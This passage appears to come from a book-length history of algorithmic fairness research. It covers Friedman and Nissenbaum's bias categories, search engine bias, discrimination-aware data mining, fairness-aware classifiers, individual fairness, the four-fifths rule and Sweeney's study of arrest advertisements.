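Alphabetical order can serve as a proxy for race even when nobody chose it for that purpose. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order before they had hired enough teachers. Stinson (2025) recounts in *Fuck the Algorithm* that children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson also describes supervising a university mathematics exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students whose names began with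 Z were Asian. The same rule sorted these students by ethnicity but did not disadvantage them, because their hall had the same desks and lighting as the others. In the 2000 US census, surnames beginning with X, Y or Z belonged to 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander and 0.75% of those who identified as white.

### Programs that learn from data

People wrote the rules for the airline displays, the scheduler, the nationality program and the residency match, and a critic with access to those rules could read them. None of the systems that Friedman and Nissenbaum discuss learned its rules from past examples.

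Their categories can still cover a learned system. A hiring model that repeats the prejudice in old personnel records has a preexisting bias, because the prejudice existed in an institution before the model did and entered the model without anyone intending it. The loan program that penalised certain neighbourhoods closely resembles the hypothetical employer's model, except that a person had decided to penalise the address.

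That difference weakens the advice to scrutinise the specification. The specification for the employer's model would be only "predict whom the staff would hire", and a designer could read it carefully without learning of the staff's prejudice. The model could also have biases from the other categories. Treating "hired by the staff" as a measure of a good applicant turns a vague human idea into something a computer can process, which Friedman and Nissenbaum listed as a source of technical bias. Emergent bias could arise if the employer later used the model in a city with a different population.

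### Value sensitive design

Friedman's work moved from diagnosing bias towards value sensitive design, a general method for building systems. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) is the main statement of the method. A designer using the method works out whom a system affects and what is at stake for them, studies those people, and examines or redesigns the technology, going back and forth between these tasks.

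In one project, Friedman and her collaborators studied cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. They first worked out what informed consent to a cookie requires. Among other things, the person must receive accurate information, understand it and be free to refuse. They then compared successive versions of the two leading web browsers and found that in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user. They built a version of the Mozilla browser with a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived. Trials with users led them to add the requirement that requests for consent not distract people too much, because people who see too many requests stop reading them.

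This practical research on a moral question produced working software. But bias was now one concern among many, including privacy, trust, autonomy and physical welfare. The other two projects in the 2006 chapter were video "windows" for offices without a view and a simulation for planning land use and transport. The simulation raised questions of fairness between interest groups, but none of the three projects involved a program that learned to make decisions about individuals. Later work extended to implantable medical devices and information systems for transitional justice (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017, *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*).

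### Search engines

Nissenbaum also studied search engines, which would soon reach far more people than Sabre. In *Shaping the web* (2000), Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically exclude some sites and give prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. A search engine finds pages largely by following links, so it can easily miss a page that few others link to. Links also affect ranking. Google's PageRank counts a link as a vote for the page it points to and gives more weight to votes from authoritative sites. Introna and Nissenbaum feared that this bias would narrow the web, whose appeal was its openness, and doubted that competition between search companies would prevent it.

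Few users had reason to suspect any of this. According to an essay published by InformIT, a website for technology professionals, automation gives search engines a "veneer of objectivity" because machines rather than editors appear to make the choices.

In *Search engine coverage bias* (2004), Liwen Vaughan and Mike Thelwall tested the claim that search engines were biased. They found that three major search engines covered American commercial sites much better than those from China, Taiwan and Singapore. A site's language did not affect its coverage, but the number of links to it did. They concluded that the companies had not chosen to favour American sites, which were better covered because they had built up more links. This resembles later findings about machine learning, since a neutral procedure reproduced an inequality already in its data.

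Introna and Nissenbaum had proposed public oversight of search engines and full disclosure of how they rank pages. Ten years later, Granka (2010), in *The Politics of Search*, found that the industry had largely developed without either. Granka, who worked at Google and studied at Stanford, argued against full disclosure because spammers would use the details to push their pages up the rankings, and competitors would copy them, leaving users with several engines that gave the same results. The general principles of ranking were already in textbooks, and companies kept only the exact weights secret.

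By then search engines were also adjusting their rankings based on what users clicked. Granka explains that if people click the third result more often than the first two, some algorithms will move it up, and compares this to democratic voting. But people can click only on what the engine shows them, so a page that starts near the bottom has little chance of getting the clicks it needs to move up.

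### Why few computer scientists followed

The philosopher Philip Brey (1998) knew of only one study that systematically considered how computer systems violate justice, Friedman and Nissenbaum's. He said so in *The Politics of Computer Systems and the Ethics of Design*, where he proposed his own classification. One scholar's knowledge is weak evidence about a whole discipline, but it fits with how little computer scientists published on the subject in the following decade.

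The work mostly reached people who design interfaces and information systems, few of whom were building learning algorithms. Obscurity doesn't explain this very well. The 1996 article appeared in a computer science journal, and Friedman had organised a workshop on the subject at CHI '95, the main conference on human-computer interaction. *Defining the web* (Introna and Nissenbaum, 2000), a companion to the search engine article, appeared in *Computer*, a magazine for engineers and programmers of every kind. Brey (2009) classed value sensitive design as an approach within computer science rather than ethics.

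The examples in the workshop report by Friedman and colleagues suited that audience. They include an adventure game in which every playable hero was male, graphical screens that blind people could not use, and voting machines that put the text too high for short voters. Most of these harms fall on the person using the machine, and a designer can often find them by watching a wider range of people try it. The proposed remedies included discussing designs early with the people they would affect and recording biases as programmers record bugs, but nobody proposed checking training data. Brey saw that bias could also harm people who never use the program. A loan applicant, for example, can be harmed by biased software used by a bank employee who has no personal stake in whether it is biased.

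Friedman and Nissenbaum's account also gave algorithm researchers little to calculate. They usually want a quantity to improve, data to measure it on, and a way to tell whether a new version beats the old one. A test of "unreasonable or inappropriate" grounds provides none of these. The data miners who began studying discrimination in 2008 started with a numerical measure and a file of credit records. This seems to me the most convincing explanation, but it can't be the full one, because psychologists had published many fairness formulas by 1976 and computer scientists had ignored those too.

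Many of the most visible uses of machine learning were still in spam filters and advertising, so a researcher in 2000 could reasonably have thought of bias as a problem for interface designers.

### Later revisions of the three categories

Brey objected in 1998 that the categories sort biases by cause and so do not measure how much harm they do. He instead grouped biased systems by effect, into those that exclude some people, those that some people can use only with extra effort, and those whose information serves some people less well. To judge how serious a bias is, he used the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things that anyone needs whatever their plans in life, such as income, opportunities and rights. In Brey's view, a system is unjust if it leaves some users significantly worse off in these goods than others and those users have no reasonable alternative. By that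 standard, the bias in the adventure game is minor, while bias in a loan program may be grave.

Stinson calls the categories a good starting point but finds them too coarse. Her example is Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps in the road as people drove and reported them to help decide where to send repair crews. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they reported more bumps. This bias could count as preexisting because wealth was already unequal, as technical because the app needed certain phones, or as emergent because the designers had misjudged who would be able to use it. Stinson proposes asking where in the system the bias lies and, separately, who, if anyone, is to blame for it. The questions need separate answers because careful people can collect a biased dataset and well-meaning programmers can build an unfair model.

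Stinson looks for bias in the choice of problem, the collection of data, the design of the algorithm, and the building and use of the model. She disagrees with researchers who trace bias to data alone. In 2020 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine learning systems "are biased when data is biased". Stinson responds with the example of the Toronto schools, where the list of surnames was accurate and there was no error in the data to correct.

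Other researchers have written similar lists for machine learning without starting from the 1996 categories. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) compares several of them. David Danks and Alex London, for instance, distinguish bias in the training data from "transfer context bias", which arises when people use a system outside the setting it was built for. This is close to what Friedman and Nissenbaum called emergent bias. Simon and colleagues also report that Roel Dobbe and co-authors criticize research on fairness in machine learning for concentrating on preexisting bias, the prejudice already in the data, and neglecting the technical and emergent kinds.

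## Data miners find discrimination in learned rules, 2008 to 2012

Data mining is the search for patterns in large databases. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), three computer scientists at the University of Pisa, asked how to find discrimination in a large file of past decisions. Chris Clifton had already warned in a 2003 conference tutorial that a bank could build a classifier that discriminated by race in home loans. A classifier is a model that sorts people into classes, such as good and bad credit risks. But Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, credit the Pisa group with first proposing to detect such unfairness by data mining.

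The group thought data mining could also help auditors, whose main difficulty is having to check millions of combinations of characteristics. A bank's records may show no difference between men and women overall, even though older women hardly ever get a car loan. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, the longer version of the 2008 work, compare this to the superstition about black cats crossing one's path, in which cats, black things and crossing a path are unlucky only in combination.

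### Rules, confidence and extended lift

A classification rule has the form "if a person has these characteristics, then the outcome is this". Its confidence is the share of people with those characteristics who had that outcome. Its support is the share of all records that match both the characteristics and the outcome. Standard algorithms could already list every rule in a database above a chosen level of support.

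The Pisa group divided the "if" part in two. One part describes a group that may face discrimination (A), and the other describes the context (B), such as a city or the purpose of a loan. If C is the outcome, then

extended lift = confidence(A and B → C) / confidence(B → C)

The extended lift is how many times more common an outcome is in a group than among everyone in the same context. In the researchers' invented example, 25% of the New Yorkers in a lender's records have bad credit, compared with 75% of the black New Yorkers, so the extended lift is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

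The auditor also chooses a threshold, α (alpha), and counts a rule as discriminatory if its extended lift is at least α. The New York rule is discriminatory at α = 3 but not at α = 4. Ruggieri and colleagues describe α as the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination, but they let the user decide where that boundary lies.

The extended lift compares a group with everyone in the context, including the group itself, which makes differences look smaller. If black applicants are a fifth of the New Yorkers in the example, only 12.5% of the others have bad credit. The black applicants' rate is three times the city's average but six times the rate for everyone else.

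The result also depends on which outcome the auditor looks at. In one set of real credit records, 84.6% of a certain group of women had good credit, compared with 96.3% of everyone in the same context, a lift of 0.88 that looks harmless. The lift for bad credit was more than 4, because 15.4% of the women had bad credit, compared with 3.7% of everyone. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, which a rule passes only if the lifts for both outcomes are below α.

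### Finding redlining without race in the data

Lenders often do not record race. Suppose the New York file has no race column but yields the rule that people from neighbourhood 10451 have bad credit, with a confidence of 0.95. An auditor cannot tell from the rule alone whether it affects black people in particular. The auditor then learns from the census that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black.

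Take 100 people from the neighbourhood. Ninety-five have bad credit and five have good credit, and 80 of the 100 are black. The arrangement that looks best for the lender is the one in which all five people with good credit are black. Even then, 75 of the 80 black residents have bad credit:

confidence for black residents ≥ 1 − 0.05/0.80 = 0.9375

Their extended lift, compared with the city's 25%, is at least 0.9375/0.25 = 3.75. The auditor has found a heavy burden on black residents even though the file does not record race. Ruggieri and colleagues compare this to a familiar problem in privacy research, where someone can identify the people in an anonymous database by combining it with outside information.

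The calculation does not show that the lender prefers white residents of the same neighbourhood, because at most five of the other 20 people have good credit, so at least 75% of them have bad credit too. The result fits the legal idea of disparate impact. The 93.75% figure also assumes that the lender's applicants resemble the census population. If black people make up a smaller share of the neighbourhood's applicants than of its residents, the true figure could be lower.

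Nor does the calculation cover black New Yorkers in general. For that, the auditor needs to know what share of them live in the neighbourhood. The guaranteed minimum for the whole city is that share multiplied by 0.9375, which exceeds the city's average of 25% only if the share is above about 27%. The group proved a general theorem that combines the two pieces of outside information:

confidence(A and B → C) ≥ β₁ × (1 − (1 − γ)/β₂)

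Here γ is the confidence of the neighbourhood rule, β₂ is the share of the neighbourhood that belongs to the group, and β₁ is the share of the group that lives in the neighbourhood.

### The German credit records

The Pisa group tested its method on the German credit dataset, a public file of 1,000 bank customers, each marked as good or bad credit. The lecture slides *Discrimination Discovery* describe the dataset as small and used in many papers about discrimination. The researchers checked for discrimination against four groups: women who were married, separated or divorced; people aged 53 or over; foreign workers; and people who were unemployed, or unskilled and non-resident.

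Ruggieri and colleagues report that women in the first group with no known savings had bad credit 27% of the time, compared with 17.8% of everyone with no known savings, a lift of 1.52 and well below an α of 3. Among people who wanted to buy a used car, 16.5% had bad credit. All the older women who wanted to buy one and were or had been married had bad credit, a lift of 6.06.

That second rule had a support of 0.3%, so it describes three people. If bad credit were unrelated to age or sex, three random used-car buyers would all have it less than once in 200 tries. But at this level of support the search had produced 20 million rules about the chosen groups, and a search that large will find many striking coincidences. An even higher lift, of 9, came from a context of 18 people with large savings and a few years in their jobs. The only two with bad credit were also the only two older people.

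The group soon took up this problem. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) added tests of statistical significance, which courts usually expect in discrimination cases. The German results show that the method can find candidates for investigation, but because they lack such tests, they are weak evidence that the bank discriminated against anyone.

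The dataset was better suited to testing the redlining theorem. It recorded sex and age group, so the researchers could hide a protected attribute, infer the lift from other information, and check the answer. In one context, 16.7% of customers aged 30 or under had bad credit, compared with 2.7% of all customers. If an auditor knows that 95% of these young customers are women from the first group, and that 70% of such women in the context are young, the theorem gives a lift of at least 3.19 for the women. The true value was 3.37.

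The researchers took their outside information from the dataset itself, and found that an auditor could use it to infer 390 rules with a lift of at least 4. Real auditors would rarely know that much. When the researchers limited the information to facts with no more than three conditions, which is closer to what a census provides, the strongest rules an auditor could infer were two with a lift of 2.45.

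They also studied 827 loans from another bank, where the label recorded whether the customer had repaid without trouble. Among customers with loans of about three years in districts with high crime and unemployment, about 6% had trouble repaying. The rate was 25% among those whose district had only one or two cities, all of whom were 57 or older. A bank that learned to avoid such districts would be following an accurate record of repayment, but it would also be turning away older people. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average record of their group.

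### Deleting the protected attribute

A new model can still learn discrimination that has already been found in old records. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, addressed how to prevent this, a problem they had worked on since 2009 at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. They measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, which is 25 percentage points for the invented employer's staff.

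They first tried the obvious remedy. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of questions about their features, on four real datasets, with and without the protected attribute:

| Dataset | Gap in predictions, attribute included | Gap in predictions, attribute deleted |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 points | 9.3 points |
| US census income | 16.5 points | 16.7 points |
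| US communities and crime | 40.1 points | 38.1 points |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.9 points | 17.9 points |

The census income dataset, often called Adult, has 48,842 records of people's work, education and family circumstances. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Deleting the column for sex slightly widened the gap. Another column gives the person's role in the household, with values including "husband" and "wife", so a model can still mostly infer sex. In the Dutch records, where the model predicted whether someone had a prestigious occupation, deleting the column for sex halved the gap. How well deletion works depends on the other columns, as it did in the two-district hiring data.

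### Massaging and reweighing

Kamiran and Calders repaired the training data instead, so that any standard learning procedure could then use it. Their first method, which they called massaging, changes some of the labels. In the hiring example, the staff hired 50 of 100 As and 25 of 100 Bs. Massaging marks some rejected Bs as hired and the same number of hired As as rejected, until the rates match. The number of swaps is

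swaps = gap × (number of As) × (number of Bs) / (total) = 0.25 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 12.5

If we double every number in the file to avoid fractions of a person, 25 swaps leave each group with 75 hires out of 200, or 37.5%. To choose whom to swap, Kamiran and Calders train a model on the original data and rank everyone by its scores. They relabel the highest-scoring rejected Bs as hired and the lowest-scoring hired As as rejected. These people are closest to the borderline, so changing their labels reduces the model's accuracy the least.

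The second method, reweighing, leaves every label alone but makes some records count for more than others during training. The weight of a record is

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In the hiring example, half the applicants are Bs and 37.5% of all applicants were hired, so hired Bs would be expected to make up 18.75% of the file. They make up only 12.5%, so their weight is 18.75 divided by 12.5, or 1.5.

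| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 50 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| A, rejected | 50 | 1.25 | 62.5 |
| B, hired | 25 | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| B, rejected | 75 | 0.83 | 62.5 |

Both groups now have a weighted hiring rate of 37.5%, and so does each of the two districts. The employer's model uses only the district, so it now scores both districts the same, and the gap between the groups in its predictions disappears.

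Massaging can fail on the same records. If the ranking, like the model, uses only the district, the 25 Bs promoted in the doubled file consist of 15 from district 1 and 10 from district 2, and so do the 25 demoted As. Each district gains as many hires as it loses, so the model learns the same two rates, 47.5% and 27.5%. Ranking people by group as well as district avoids this. Within each group, the staff hired at the same rate from both districts, so the swaps would fall on people at random and even out the two districts' hiring rates.

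On real data, massaging and a third method, preferential sampling, generally did better than reweighing. Preferential sampling duplicates or removes borderline records instead of weighting them. In one test on the census data, where the decision tree could use a person's sex, it cut the gap from 16.5 points to 3.3 and lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. Kamiran and Calders applied their repairs only to the training data and measured accuracy on unaltered records.

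About 76% of the people in the file earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everybody would be about 76% accurate. The tree had beaten that by about ten points, and the repair lowered its accuracy by 1.75 points, nearly a fifth of that advantage.

Kamiran and Calders also proved that some loss is unavoidable for a model that reproduces the labels perfectly. If the total number of acceptances stays the same, the smallest possible loss is

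loss of accuracy = 2 × (share of As) × (share of Bs) × (reduction in gap)

For the invented employer, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points. Massaging changes the same share of labels, 25 of the 200 in the original file. For less accurate models that give scores, the first reductions in discrimination lose less accuracy, because the predictions for borderline people were already uncertain.

### Changing the learning procedure

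Other researchers changed the model instead of the data. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) adapted naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence about the outcome. The first approach changed the probability of a favourable decision. The second trained one model for each group and balanced them. The third assumed that every person has a hidden, unbiased label behind the recorded one, and estimated that hidden label.

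The second approach, called two naive Bayes, worked best. After training the two models, the procedure measures the gap in their decisions. If the models accept fewer people overall than the training data did, it makes acceptance slightly more likely for the disadvantaged group. Otherwise, it makes acceptance slightly less likely for the favoured group. It repeats these steps until the gap is gone. This keeps the total number of acceptances close to the original.

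Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. A regularizer is an extra penalty that steers training towards weights with some desirable property besides a good fit to the labels, and theirs penalised any dependence of the predictions on the protected attribute:

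quantity to minimise = misfit to the labels + η × dependence + a standard penalty on large weights

dependence = Σ P(outcome, group) × ln [ P(outcome, group) / (P(outcome) × P(group)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of predicted outcome and group. The fraction inside the logarithm is the reciprocal of Kamiran and Calders's weight. If outcome and group are unrelated, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. The user sets η (eta) to control how much dependence matters compared with accuracy.

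Kamishima and colleagues compared the two approaches on 16,281 records from the census income dataset. In these records, the share of men who had high incomes was 19 percentage points higher than the share of women who did.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 82.2% | 33.2 points |
| Naive Bayes, sex deleted | 82.6% | 26.7 points |
| Two naive Bayes | 81.3% | −0.2 points |
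| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 18.9 points |
| Logistic regression, sex deleted | 85.0% | 18.4 points |
| With regularizer, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points |
| With regularizer, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points |
| With regularizer, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 point |

Ordinary naive Bayes widened the gap from 19 points in the data to 33 in its predictions. Kamishima and colleagues explain that learning methods tend to fit simple, common patterns. Women with high incomes were rare in the file, so the model tended to miss them. Logistic regression, trained on the same records, hardly changed the gap. So some of the unfairness in a model's predictions can come from the choice of method rather than the data.

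Two naive Bayes removed the whole gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The regularizer nearly removed it at η = 30, but by then the model was scarcely more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. Kamishima and colleagues accepted that the regularizer removed dependence less efficiently, but they saw an advantage for it in credit scoring. Two naive Bayes raises scores for everyone in the disadvantaged group alike, whatever their ability to repay, while the regularizer reduces the influence of features tied to the protected attribute and relies more on the others.

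Five years later, Kamishima and colleagues offered an explanation for the difference. Their regularizer made the predicted probabilities independent of sex, but applying a cut-off to turn those probabilities into decisions can bring the gap back. Two naive Bayes measures the gap in the final decisions. When they changed the regularizer to do the same, its results became much fairer.

Both models use a person's sex to make the prediction. Under American law, an employer that did this would risk a disparate treatment claim, even if it aimed to help women. Kamiran and Calders saw the problem and designed their repairs so that the finished model would not need the protected attribute. They thought it contradictory to use the attribute in a decision that was not supposed to depend on it.

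### What the researchers assumed about the labels

All these repairs aim to equalise rates of favourable outcomes, but all the tests measure accuracy as agreement with the recorded labels. In the example of the invented employer, repairing a model that perfectly copied the staff's decisions would lower its measured accuracy by 12.5 points, but only because it would no longer reproduce their discrimination.

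Kamiran and Calders acknowledged that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. They still insisted on it because any other standard would require them to guess which labels were wrong, and a test built on those guesses would favour methods based on the same guesses. Massaging promotes the Bs who most resemble the people the staff liked, rather than identifying those the staff wrongly rejected.

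In other cases the labels are correct and the loss of accuracy is real. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. If such help is more common in some ethnic groups, ethnicity improves the bank's forecasts, but using it is still illegal. They also cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although male drivers had more accidents. American insurers had won in the early 1980s with the kind of argument the court rejected.

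Requiring equal rates can also be too strict. Kamiran and Calders thought it acceptable for an insurer to turn away more men than women if the reason was that men had had more crashes. Žliobaitė and colleagues examined a similar case in 2011, in which a university admits a smaller share of women because more women apply to its most competitive programmes. They proposed a way to remove only the part of a gap that such reasons do not explain. Someone still has to decide which reasons are legitimate, as Friedman and Nissenbaum had found with "unreasonable" grounds.

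Kamishima and colleagues called unfair labels and unfair sampling a "negative legacy". They considered it hard to detect or correct without additional information, such as a small set of records with fair labels, and their own method did not attempt to do either.

The datasets could not show whether their labels were fair. The census file records incomes, which nobody decides in the way that a bank decides on a loan. The 19-point gap between men and women may partly reflect discrimination by employers, but it also reflects differences in hours and occupation, and the experiments did not separate these causes. Later critics discussed the suitability of such datasets in more detail.

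The experiments showed that a model trained on real records can reproduce or widen the gap between two groups, even after someone deletes the protected attribute. They also showed that changing the data or the method can remove most of that gap, with a measurable loss of accuracy. Before these experiments, a sceptic could have dismissed the redlining problem as one found only in invented examples.

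### Why few people outside data mining noticed

The St George's affair had been a public scandal but had posed no hard technical problem. The data miners were working on a difficult, measurable problem, but the people in their files were anonymous and no company was using their models, so journalists and regulators had little to act on.

The researchers did try to reach a wider audience. In October 2011, KDnuggets, a news site for data miners, published *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011). The article, which had co-authors from several law faculties, set out a plan for interdisciplinary research. Five years later, Ruggieri and Turini (2016) wrote in *A KDD process for discrimination discovery* that practitioners and legal scholars would accept these methods only if computer scientists could provide case studies and a settled procedure.

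The word "discrimination" was another obstacle, because in data mining it often just means telling classes apart, which every classifier does. Kamishima and colleagues chose "fairness" in 2012 partly to avoid this confusion, and partly because they thought the methods had other uses, such as recommending friends without regard to a person's politics. They described the research as "just beginning".

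This research gained recognition after the field had grown. Calders and Verwer received a Test of Time Award in 2020 for their work on naive Bayes. According to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), the awards chairs called the work "ahead of the current trend" on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. The software toolkit AIF360 now includes the 2012 regularizer.

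## Fairness gets mathematical and legal definitions, 2011 to 2015

The Pisa group looked for discrimination in decisions that people had already made, and Kamiran and Calders tried to reduce it in new models. Neither method could guarantee similar treatment for similar people. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues set out to provide that guarantee, though they cite none of the Pisa group's work. Cynthia Dwork had helped to invent differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results of a database query reveal very little about any one person in the database. The new definition of fairness generalises differential privacy.

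Dwork and colleagues used online advertising as their main example. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2010 that a tracking company sorted website visitors into 66 groups by their browsing, location and shopping, and that Capital One used the groups to decide which credit cards to show each visitor. Steering minorities towards worse credit offers is illegal. The researchers looked for a condition that would protect people without relying on the good faith of the company making the offers.

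### Similar people, similar treatment

Their principle, now called individual fairness, is that people who are similar for a particular task should be treated similarly. To make this exact, they measure two distances. The first, d(x, y), is how much two people x and y differ in ways that matter for the task, from 0 for no difference to 1. The second, D, is how differently the system treats them. The system, M, gives each person a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of acceptance and a 30% chance of rejection. It is fair if, for every pair of people,

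D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

One way to calculate D is to add up the differences between the two people's probabilities for each outcome and halve the total. If the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, D is the difference between their chances of acceptance. So if x has a 70% chance and y is at a distance of 0.1 from x, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

The condition uses probabilities because a fixed cut-off would accept one person and reject another who is almost identical. With probabilities, the chance of acceptance can rise gradually. Many systems satisfy the condition, including one that treats everyone the same, and linear programming, a standard technique, can find the one that costs the company least.

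All 200 of the invented employer's applicants were equally qualified, so the distance between any two of them is 0 and they must all have the same chance of being accepted. With 75 places, the employer would have to hold a lottery that gives each applicant a 37.5% chance. A model that accepts everyone in district 1 and nobody in district 2 violates the condition for every pair of applicants from different districts.

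### What equal acceptance rates can hide

The data miners had mostly tried to equalise acceptance rates across groups. Dwork and colleagues call this form of group fairness statistical parity, and they give three cases in which the rates are equal but the treatment is still unfair.

In one case, a company interviews the same share of each group but deliberately picks weak candidates from the minority. Their poor results give the company a record that seems to justify future discrimination. A careless company could create the same record by choosing minority candidates at random. In another case, the most talented students in one group go into engineering and the most talented in the other go into finance. An employer that looks for finance graduates regardless of group will pick the wrong people from the first group, even if it accepts equal shares of both. In the third, an advertisement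 reaches equal shares of two groups, but only those members of one group who are likely to want the product and those members of the other who are not. Nearly everyone who responds will come from the first group.

Individual fairness rules out favouring weak candidates over strong ones, but it does not always produce equal acceptance rates across groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap it allows equals the earthmover distance between the groups. That distance is the least that one group's members would have to change, on average, for the group as a whole to match the other. If it is 0.2, the rates can differ by up to 20 percentage points.

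They also proposed a way to equalise the rates when the groups do differ. The method matches each member of the disadvantaged group with members of the other group, keeping the distances between them as small as possible, and gives each person the treatment their matches receive. Similar people within a group still receive similar treatment, but similar people from different groups may not. Thorndike had said in 1971 that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups would always conflict, and this method limits how much individual fairness an institution has to give up to achieve group fairness.

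### Who decides how similar people are

The guarantee is only as good as the distance d, which Dwork and colleagues had no general way to obtain. They called obtaining d one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally, d would reflect how similar people truly are. In practice, they expected it to be society's best approximation, which should be public and open to revision. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

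They pointed out that institutions already use such measures, including credit scores and colleges' combinations of grades and test scores. But a credit score can reflect past discrimination. If it puts two equally reliable borrowers far apart, the condition allows a lender to treat them very differently. Dwork and colleagues accepted that a society might want to adjust the distance, as some colleges do when they add points to disadvantaged students' SAT scores. Friedman and Nissenbaum had left people to judge which grounds for a decision are reasonable. The new definition requires the same judgement, expressed as a number for every pair of people.

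Later work reduced how many of these numbers are needed. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) describes a learning procedure in which someone still has to supply them, but only for a limited number of pairs of people. The procedure guarantees similar treatment, on average, for similar groups.

Richard Zemel, Dwork and three colleagues took a more practical approach in "Learning Fair Representations" (2013). Their method replaces each person's record with the probabilities that the person fits each of several typical profiles. They trained it to keep as much of the original information as possible and predict the label well, while making each profile equally common in both groups. Žliobaitė's *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) groups this method with Kamishima and colleagues' regularizer because both add a fairness penalty to the quantity that training minimises.

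### The four-fifths rule as a test on data

American regulators already had a numerical test for unequal results, the EEOC's four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agency treats the difference as evidence of disparate impact. The invented employer's staff hired 25% of the Bs and 50% of the As, a ratio of 0.5, so their hiring would fail the test.

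The rule applies to decisions already made. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and three colleagues turned it into a test of data that might be used to make decisions. They drew on the work of both the data miners and Dwork's group, and they credited *Griggs v. Duke Power* with helping to start the project.

Their idea is that a decision rule can put a group at a disadvantage only if the data give some indication of who belongs to it. Suppose a rule accepts a share a of group A and a share b of group B, and b is no more than 0.8 × a. Now use the decisions to guess each person's group, A for those accepted and B for those rejected. The guess is wrong for a share b of the Bs and a share 1 − a of the As, so

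average error = (b + 1 − a)/2 ≤ 1/2 − b/8

Tossing a coin would give an average error of 1/2. If nobody can guess people's groups from the data with an average error as low as 1/2 − b/8, then no rule that uses only those data and accepts a share b of group B can fail the four-fifths test. In the two-district example, guessing from the district is wrong for 10% of each group, which is far below the limit of 48.75% for a rule that accepts 10% of the Bs, so the data fail. A pass is less certain than the formula suggests, because nobody can try every way of guessing. In practice, it means that a good learning algorithm could not guess the groups with an error as low as the limit.

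If the data fail the test, Feldman and colleagues repair them by adjusting each feature based on a person's rank within their own group. A woman who scored higher than 90% of women and a man who scored higher than 90% of men would get the same new score, so the score would no longer reveal anyone's sex. This closely resembles race-norming, which Congress banned for employment tests in 1991, so an American employer that adjusted test scores this way to avoid disparate impact could break the law.

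The four-fifths rule compares acceptance rates, so it misses the same abuses as statistical parity. It can also miss a biased model. In an example from Žliobaitė, a program ranks every candidate of one nationality above every candidate of another, although the two groups are equally qualified. If the employer interviews everyone, the acceptance rates are equal, but the program will discriminate once there are fewer places than candidates. By 2016 Žliobaitė found that researchers were using dozens of measures of discrimination, some of them contradictory.

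### Names and arrest advertisements

The research on these definitions relied on proofs and tests on old data, but Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found evidence of discrimination in a product that people used every day. A Google search for her name brought up the advertisement "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. She paid to see the records and found no arrest under that name. Searches for "Jill Schneider" brought up a neutral advertisement from the same company, even though it had arrest records for someone with that name.

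To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, collected 63 first names given mostly to black babies or mostly to white babies. Nearly all came from two earlier studies, one of which had found that employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than otherwise identical applicants with black-sounding names. Sweeney then searched for professionals with degrees and people active on social media, and found the full names of 2,184 real people with these first names. Of these, 835 had a black-identifying first name and 1,349 a white-identifying one. Where she could find a photograph, it showed a black person for 88% of the black-identifying names and a white person for 96% of the white-identifying names.

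In September and October 2012, Sweeney searched for each full name on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's advertisements. She cleared the browser's history before each search, so that earlier searches would not affect the results, and used different computers in different parts of the country. These are the results for Instant Checkmate:

| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
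|---|---|---|
| Reuters: advertisements | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, with the word "arrest" | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Google: advertisements | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, suggesting an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

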